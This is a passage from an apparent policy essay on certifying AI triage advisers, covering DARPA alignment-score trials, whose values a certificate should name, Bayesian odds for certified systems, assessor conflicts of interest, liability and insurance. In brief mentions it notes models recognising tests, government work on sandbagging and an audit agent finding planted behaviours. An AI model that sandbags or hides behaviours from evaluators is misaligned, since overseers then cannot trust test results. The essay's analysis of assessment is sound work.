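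The programme's first phase also used an AI that retrieves and adapts similar past cases. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, describes this AI.

An *alignment score* expresses how closely the AI's choices resemble the person's. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ:

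divergence = H(average of the two distributions) − average of their two H values.

Here H is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. For a choice between two options, entropy is 0 if someone always picks the same one and 1 if they flip a coin. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

As a simplified example, suppose a medic puts the more deserving patient first in 80% of dilemmas, and the alignment score is 1 minus the divergence. An adviser that does so in 60% of dilemmas scores 0.97, and one that does so in only 20% still scores 0.72, which could look respectable on a certificate. The score also doesn't measure whether the medic and the adviser favour the more deserving patient in the same dilemmas. If each did so 80% of the time, but independently of the other, the adviser would score a perfect 1 and still disagree with the medic in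 32% of cases.

Cohn and colleagues had the opposite problem with an earlier method, which typically gave scores of only 0.3 to 0.5 even to AI systems designed to match their target. A certificate that includes an alignment score should therefore also include the share of individual cases in which the adviser and its target agree, and the score of a deliberately opposed adviser.

Finally, participants see decisions by an AI set to the available target closest to their own profile, an AI set to the target furthest from it, and a baseline AI with no target. They rate how much they trust each one and choose which they would delegate to. By design, they don't know which is which. In the first phase, the researchers also didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had made the decisions.

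### Whether matched values increased trust

The first phase had mixed results. In a dry run with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then shortened the scenarios, added scores for injury severity and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. In the next study, alignment on the preference for saving as many lives as possible predicted trust. Results for the other attribute, the preference for patients likely to recover well, were weak or inconsistent.

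The team found a link for both attributes after recalculating the scores using answers from a separate reference group. The new method may well be better, but the researchers adopted it after the old one gave disappointing results, so it needs testing on new data. In its account of the first phase, Kitware mentions the higher trust ratings but not the dry run.

The strongest results come from 64 military medical staff in the trial that McVay and colleagues describe. The team had recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii.

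| Outcome | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, with AI matched on one attribute | 63 people, 189 ratings | r = 0.22 |
| Trust, with AI matched on several attributes | 64 people, 256 ratings | r = 0.23 |
| Choice between the aligned AI and the baseline | 256 observations | Aligned AI chosen 85% of the time |
| Link between alignment and that choice | The same 256 | Odds ratio 2.75 |

With a correlation of 0.22, alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). If both quantities follow a bell curve, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen AI decision-makers gets the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate is also imprecise. If all 256 ratings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is roughly 0.11 to 0.34.

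The odds ratio means a one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned AI by 2.75. If the odds were even to begin with, that would raise the probability from 50% to 73%. The slides don't define the unit, so the figure is hard to compare with other studies.

A weak correlation with trust is compatible with an 85% preference. The correlation includes differences between people, some of whom give every decision-maker high trust ratings. In a forced choice, the same person compares two decision-makers side by side, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Because participants had to pick one, the 85% also doesn't measure how many would have preferred to delegate to neither.

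DARPA had set a target of 85% for this preference in the programme's second phase. It had also set targets for how well alignment scores should agree with trust ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. An intraclass correlation is normally no higher than r on the same data, so the trust results appear to miss both of these targets.

The profiles seem to capture more than how people answer dilemmas. McVay and colleagues report that the profiles also predicted behaviour in a virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated. The slides give no effect sizes for these predictions.

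The programme has also produced academic papers on the same question. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper, and *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* appeared in a scientific journal in October 2025. Neither should count as an independent replication until someone has checked who ran the study, because Summerville and one of her co-authors also worked on the trial in the slides. DARPA bars contractors from both building the systems and running the evaluation, but the slides list two Kitware researchers among those responsible for the work.

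### Agreement among civilians, and trust in a visible AI

Untrained civilians also tend to trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues recruited 263 people with no medical training. After making triage choices, participants saw a scripted decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among participants from a paid online work platform and 0.15 among those from Reddit. Among participants who had to click a button to see the decision-maker's reasons, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87.

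In Smith and colleagues' experiment, showing reasons multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when the person and the decision-maker disagreed, and by about 1.1 when they agreed. Yet the paper concludes that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. The underlying estimates were not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish whether explanations help more when people agree or disagree.

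British researchers ran a similar trial with DARPA in October 2025, at a barracks in Colchester and an air base. An AI that mirrored or contradicted participants' priorities acted as "lead medic" in a simulated disaster, Langford reports in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. The researchers revealed only afterwards that it was an AI, and they were still analysing the results when he wrote.

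Hiding that an adviser is an AI makes the comparison of values fairer, but a hospital's staff would know that their certified adviser was a machine. Previous research doesn't settle whether knowing this would raise or lower their trust. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person.

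### Trust and better care

None of these trials tested whether patients did better with a matched adviser. The programme chose dilemmas with no agreed right answer, and nobody treated a real patient. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, but a medic can be willing to delegate to an AI that makes the same mistakes he does.

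The alignment score doesn't solve this problem, because DARPA asked researchers to design it to correlate with trust. Cohn and colleagues go further and use the score to measure trustworthiness. If developers choose among scoring methods by how well each predicts trust, a high score may mainly show that people will like the adviser. An assessor would need to check the score against something other than trust, such as whether the adviser follows the same priorities in new cases.

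Real triage also involves medical facts that an adviser can get wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating sensibly means weighing an AI's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Suppose one adviser shares a nurse's priorities exactly but misjudges the injuries of 10% of patients. Another misjudges only 3%, but its priorities lead it to choose differently from the nurse for a further 4%. If all these errors are equally serious, the nurse should prefer the second adviser, which goes wrong for 7% of patients. The paper also proves that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, even if the human and the AI both reason flawlessly and the AI's reasoning is transparent. A hospital that delegates only a narrow set of decisions needs less alignment.

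The trials don't show that a certificate would have the same effect as matched values. Participants saw the AI's decisions and could judge the match themselves, while a nurse who reads "aligned with your priorities" has to trust the assessor. In the label experiments, people responded to such labels without seeing what the system would do. The programme also aims to let AI decide without human supervision, whereas the fictional triage adviser only makes proposals. A nurse might prefer to delegate to an AI that thinks as she does, but learn more from an adviser that sometimes disagrees with her.

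There is no evidence on patients, since none of the participants was waiting for treatment. The military participants were professionals judging another decision-maker, and the civilians in Smith and colleagues' experiment also made triage choices.

### Whose values the certificate should name

The programme's attributes show why anyone calling an adviser "aligned" needs to say which values it is aligned with. Hu and colleagues define fairness as valuing no one more because of their group membership, identity or past actions. By that definition, an adviser set to a high merit or affiliation focus is unfair by design.

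Following a value-matched adviser could also break the law. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. Suppose a medic tends to treat members of his own unit before more badly wounded strangers. An adviser that copied him would earn a high alignment score, but anyone who followed its advice could violate the Convention.

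The case for matching an AI adviser's values to the *user's* is that the medic or nurse has to act on the advice and live with the result. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, a review by Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, says that emergencies that force medical staff to make repeated triage decisions raise the risk of *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having acted against one's values. DARPA gives the example of a field hospital commander who would be held responsible for an AI's decisions and so would want it to decide as she does. In a civilian hospital, however, matching the user could make a patient's place in the queue depend on which nurse was on duty.

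An *institution* can set the same rules for every shift, publish them and answer for them. But its written policy may not settle the hardest cases. DARPA suggests filling these gaps with the judgement of carefully chosen experts, who don't have to agree. It expected the trusted group in its evaluations to be as small as three to five people, and required first-phase systems to match the largest cluster of opinion. If three of five experts favoured one approach, the other two might have no influence on the adviser. A certificate based on expert judgement should include the number of experts, who chose them and how far they disagreed.

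The *affected person* has the most to lose. McVay and colleagues mention that an AI might one day act as a patient's advocate, taking account of the patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities. That could work well when a patient is choosing between two treatments, but it can't settle the order of a queue, because several patients may each want to go first.

The *public* has a claim because it pays for many hospitals and because anyone might need one. People who don't yet know whether they will be the urgent patient or the one who waits may also judge the rules more impartially. But members of the public also disagree with one another. *ALIGN* also set language models to match survey answers from groups that differed in region, education and income, so calling an adviser "aligned with the public" would require specifying which part of the public. A majority might also support a rule that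 treats a minority unfairly.

For hospital triage, the institution's written policy seems the best main target, provided that it complies with the law and that patients and the public had a say in it. It is also the easiest to check. A certificate could name each kind of target as follows:

| Target | Possible wording | What the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| User | "Matches the measured priorities of the nurse on duty" | Tests with many different profiles, and a way to keep profiles up to date |
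| Institution | "Follows edition 7 of the hospital's triage policy" | The policy, and rulings on cases that it leaves open |
| Affected person | "Follows the treatment preferences the patient has recorded" | Recorded preferences, and a rule for conflicts between patients |
| Public | "Follows the priorities that the health authority set after consultation" | The published priorities, and a record of who took part |

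A hospital could also combine targets by putting the law first and its own policy second, and letting the nurse's priorities decide only where both leave a choice. An assessor could test this by setting the adviser to extreme profiles, such as the strongest possible preference for hospital staff, and checking whether it then places any patient ahead of a more urgent one.

The certificate should also say who can change the target. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) distinguishes AI that its creator can steer from AI that its user can steer. If the vendor can alter the adviser's priorities remotely, any change beyond the range the assessor tested should also end the certificate.

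DARPA asked for a draft certification model for triage AI by the end of the programme's second phase. The model is supposed to set out who would benefit from such a system, when it should be adopted, and how to measure each criterion. If the intended beneficiaries include patients, the model will need evidence beyond medics' trust ratings.

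## Whether to prefer a certified system

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two triage advisers that cost the same and did equally well in demonstrations, but only one has a certificate. Preferring the certified one could be a mistake, depending on how common bad advisers are, how many of them the assessor catches, which vendors apply for certificates and how closely nurses check a certified adviser.

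### The hospital's odds

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of the 100 triage advisers on the market have a serious defect. An assessor examines all 100, catches 70% of the defective ones and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Three defective advisers and 81 sound ones pass, so a certified adviser is defective with probability 3/84, or 3.6%, compared with 10% for an untested one.

Bayes' rule gives the result for any set of numbers:

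risk after a pass = D × M ÷ [D × M + (1 − D) × (1 − F)].

D is the share of applicants with a serious defect, M is the assessor's miss rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If the assessor catches only 30% of defective advisers, M is 70% and an adviser that passes still has an 8.0% chance of having a serious defect, which is only about a fifth lower than the risk before assessment.

A rejection is more informative than a pass. The stricter assessor rejects 16 advisers, 7 of them defective, so a rejected adviser has a 44% chance of being defective. But vendors have no reason to advertise a rejection. Unless the assessor publishes its rejections, the hospital can't tell a rejected adviser from one whose vendor never applied.

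The calculation so far assumes that every vendor applies for a certificate. If vendors with weaker products apply more often, as seems to have happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal, perhaps 25% of the products submitted are defective. An adviser certified by the stricter assessor then has a 10% chance of being defective, which is no better than an untested adviser picked at random from the original market.

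Nurses also catch some of an adviser's mistakes. Suppose they stop half of the harm from an uncertified adviser but only a fifth of the harm from a certified one, because they trust it more. That drop is probably much bigger than the slight fall in intended vigilance in the bacterial infestation experiment. The last column below is the risk of a defect multiplied by the share of the harm that nurses don't stop.

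| Adviser | Risk of a serious defect | Risk after the nurses' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 10% | 5% |
| Certified, assessor catches 70% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Certified, assessor catches 30% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Certified, assessor catches 70%, weaker vendors apply more often | 10% | 8% |

The strong certificate still helps, but the weak one leaves patients worse off than no certificate. With these numbers and no adverse selection, an assessor has to catch at least 46% of defective advisers for the certificate to help patients. The *AuditBench* agent found 58% of planted behaviours with its best tool, but only 22% in the hardest group of models.

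The weak certificate does harm only because nurses check less. If they still stopped half of the harm, the certificate would lower the risk from 5% to 4%. The hospital could therefore use the certificate when buying the adviser but keep the seal off the nurses' screens.

If a defective adviser would do $10 million of harm with nobody checking it, then on the same numbers the strong certificate lowers the expected harm from $500,000 to about $286,000. The hospital should therefore pay at most about $214,000 more for a certified adviser than for an untested one.

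### The argument and its premises

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for certification. It argues that the information gap between vendors and buyers creates what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", where buyers discount every seller's claims, so sellers don't profit from better quality. The paper proposes independent certification in tiers, based on how systems perform in actual use. To reach the higher tiers, a company would have to show that its system benefits people and doesn't harm them.

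The general argument for preferring certified systems needs five premises:

1. Buyers can't reliably tell good systems from bad ones on their own.
2. Assessors can do it better.
3. Assessors report what they find.
4. People who rely on certificates don't become so careless that they cancel the benefit.
5. The preference leads vendors to build better systems, at a cost worth paying.

Even professional investors find it hard to judge AI companies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Fortune (2026) published a similar complaint, that outsiders know the leading AI companies' safety practices only from what the companies choose to disclose.

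An alternative to certification is to make companies disclose more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids both problems. Buyers also can't verify what they read. This is a good argument against voluntary disclosure, but compulsory disclosure would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet.

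It is more doubtful that assessors can judge a system better than buyers can. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models increasingly recognise tests, and that most evaluations examine a model rather than the product in use. Yet they argue that certification is feasible because developers already produce most of the evidence, including evaluations before release, and assessors mainly need to standardise and verify it. A test result can still be misleading after assessors have verified it. Assessors are much more likely to improve on buyers' judgment of the adviser's error rate on real notes than of its aims.

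An assessor also needs a standard that the company didn't write. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, supports private auditors for leading AI companies. He concedes that they would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, because nobody yet knows how to write a much better one. By contrast, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, compares independent verification to crash-testing a product. Assessing triage is closer to a crash test, because the assessor can test against the hospital's policy.

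The objection to trusting assessors' reports is that developers choose and pay the assessors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw in most current proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the state's IVO bill, warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one.

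Fathom (2026) answers that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work doesn't hold up in practice. When triage errors are rare, it could take years to discover that a verifier's work is poor, so assigning verifiers at random and repeating tests, as in Gujarat, is a better answer.

Lower vigilance is one form of *false assurance*, and it can also affect managers. A hospital might skip its own trial of a certified adviser when it would have run one for an untested adviser. Stating the certificate's limits clearly could help. According to Mondaq, California's AB 1405 requires reports on covered AI audits to describe the audit's limitations. But this only helps if managers read that part, and the better remedy is for the hospital to decide on its own checks before anyone looks at the certificates.

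Certification is meant to improve products by influencing buyers, but they often choose by price, convenience or brand. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge this and want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take certificates into account. They cite the precedent of SOC 2, a data-security examination that became practically compulsory for many suppliers once large customers started asking for it. This precedent shows that buyers can create demand for a certificate, but not that AI systems would get better, since vendors might improve only what the assessor measures.

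The paper's comparison of ten standards, laws and tools points to the same risk. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label got a "strong" rating for giving the market a signal, and its criteria don't include how often an AI system is right. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. An adviser could therefore earn every available certificate without improving on what the nurses did before. The hospital could also buy neither adviser.

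### The cost to small developers

Certification costs about the same for a vendor with few customers as for one with many. If an assessment costs $300,000, a vendor that supplies 300 hospitals can recover it by charging each $1,000, while a start-up with three customers would have to charge each $100,000. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a disclosure rule can work like a licence or a ban if few companies can afford to comply.

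A shortage of assessors would make this worse. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, describes a hypothetical country where only three firms may inspect bridges and getting an appointment takes nine months. A large company could wait, but a start-up might run out of money first.

One response is to exempt smaller companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the earlier federal draft, in July 2026. It would set different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to amuse on X, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment. Large developers below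 that threshold would need a yearly audit. The bill was still waiting for a hearing in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Exemptions by size make sense for catastrophic risks that only the most expensive models pose, but less sense for triage, where a start-up's adviser can miss a heart attack as easily as a large company's. A health authority could instead lower the price of assessment by paying for a shared bank of expert-labelled cases, as long as it kept the cases secret from all vendors. Assessors could also reuse earlier work. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, existing audits done for similar requirements if they also meet the agency's own.

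### Protection from lawsuits

Legal protection would give vendors a strong reason to seek certification, but it could also give them less reason to be careful. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, if an assessor had certified a system before it injured someone, nobody could win damages for the injury unless the misconduct was intentional. This protected companies that used the system as well as those that built it. A later version offered certified developers a much weaker protection, a presumption of due care.

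The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. A hospital could likewise have ignored its nurses' reports that the certified adviser underrated strokes. The committee pointed out that companies would even have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could make the harm seem intentional.

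In another invented example, extra monitoring would cost the triage vendor $100,000 a year and prevent injuries for which it would otherwise expect to pay $300,000, so the vendor has a financial reason to monitor. If the certificate gave it full immunity, monitoring would save it nothing in damages, and it would probably do only what the certificate requires. If the certificate instead halved what patients could expect to win, monitoring would save the vendor $150,000, which is still more than it costs.

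California's final law only lets courts consider an audit. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. According to LawAI, Connecticut's new pilot programme lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

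Governments can reward certification without changing patients' rights. Ball suggests governments could buy models only from certified companies. Public hospitals could do the same with triage advisers, though while certificates are still unreliable, it would be safer to prefer certified companies than to require certification.

### Who is choosing

A patient who arrives by ambulance doesn't choose the hospital's AI adviser, so its certificate is of little direct use to her. But she might choose a symptom checker for her phone, with no nurse there to catch its mistakes. A certificate is a reasonable tie-breaker between two such apps, but it doesn't justify staying at home if she is getting worse and the app tells her to wait.

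A hospital can collect its own evidence. Suppose a trial that replays last year's notes exposes half of the defective advisers and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Passing this trial alone would lower the risk that an adviser is defective from 10% to 5.8%. Passing it after earning the strong certificate would lower the risk from 3.6% to 2.0%. The 2.0% figure assumes that the trial is equally good at catching defects the assessor missed. If the assessor and the hospital both used tidy notes written by daytime staff, they might miss the same defects.

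Before it signs, the hospital can also ask the vendor for the failed cases, the assessor's full report and notice of every update. A certified vendor that refuses all three may be a worse choice than an uncertified vendor that agrees to them. A hospital can best use the certificate to decide which advisers to examine first.

If a regulator requires certification, every vendor in the market has to apply, so adverse selection among applicants disappears. In the invented market of 100 advisers, the strict assessor would remove 7 defective advisers and 9 sound ones. An assessor who caught only 30% of the defective advisers would remove 3 of them and the same 9 sound ones, so hospitals would lose three sound advisers for every defective one. Nurses might also be less vigilant with every adviser, since all of them would have a certificate.

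Mandatory rules also keep careless vendors from undercutting careful ones, because they set minimum requirements for everyone. Fathom promotes competition among private verifiers, but it acknowledges this advantage in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* and accepts that only governments can set such requirements.

A regulator that isn't ready to require certification can demand access to a vendor's incident logs, failed tests and training records. With the legal power to see these, it could learn things that no hospital could learn by asking. It could also give assessors this access, which might lower their miss rates. Until it knows those rates, it should treat a certificate as one piece of evidence among several.

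The regulator also has to decide what the requirement applies to. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects that the debate treats AI as a single thing, which lets any risk justify sweeping oversight. A requirement would avoid this problem if it covered only emergency triage advisers, rather than every product built on the same language model.

### Licensing, government tests, insurance and narrower systems

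Under a licensing system, a vendor needs official permission to sell the adviser. This stops untested products from reaching patients, but companies need to know how to qualify. Ball complains that in June 2026 the US government was in effect licensing the most capable models through a testing programme it called voluntary. The government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. According to Ball, not even the government knew what approval required.

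Guha and colleagues find it hard to define licensing standards that don't depend on what a system is for. A licence for triage advisers avoids that problem, but it still needs enforcement. Almost 55% of the clinical trials in a sample cited by their article broke federal rules on reporting results, and officials had been reluctant to impose penalties.

Government testing would remove the assessor's need to please its customers. According to amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits aren't enough. Ball doubts that agencies can pay experts enough or buy computing power quickly enough. He also reports that officials dismissed a new head of the US government's AI testing centre within days, which suggests that political pressure could replace commercial pressure. Ball has a stake in this debate, since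 he was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom. But the UK AI Security Institute's work on sandbagging is evidence that a government body can do demanding tests.

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that assessed them too leniently would lose its own money. Insurers already have reasons to reduce accidents, because safer customers make fewer claims and can be charged lower premiums. Car insurers, for example, monitor how their customers drive.

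AI insurers would first need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI mistakes.

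Insurance therefore can't replace assessment, though insurers could become demanding customers for it. Insurers also care only about harm that leads to claims. Many patients harmed by the adviser will never learn that it put them in the wrong category. If one in ten finds out and sues, the premium will reflect a tenth of the harm.

The hospital could also buy a system that can do less damage, such as an adviser that can raise the urgency category a nurse has chosen but never lower it. If that adviser tended to agree with tired nurses, patients would fare about as well as they would without it, as long as nurses didn't rely on it to catch their mistakes. The remaining danger is that it rates too many patients as urgent and makes the sickest wait longer, but staff would notice this within days.

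This restriction gives up some of the benefit, since the adviser can no longer correct a nurse who overrates a sprained ankle. But ordinary software can enforce it, as with the fixed rule for chest pain, whatever the adviser's aims are. If the only available certificates come from assessors with unknown miss rates, an uncertified adviser with this restriction could be safer to buy than a certified one without it.
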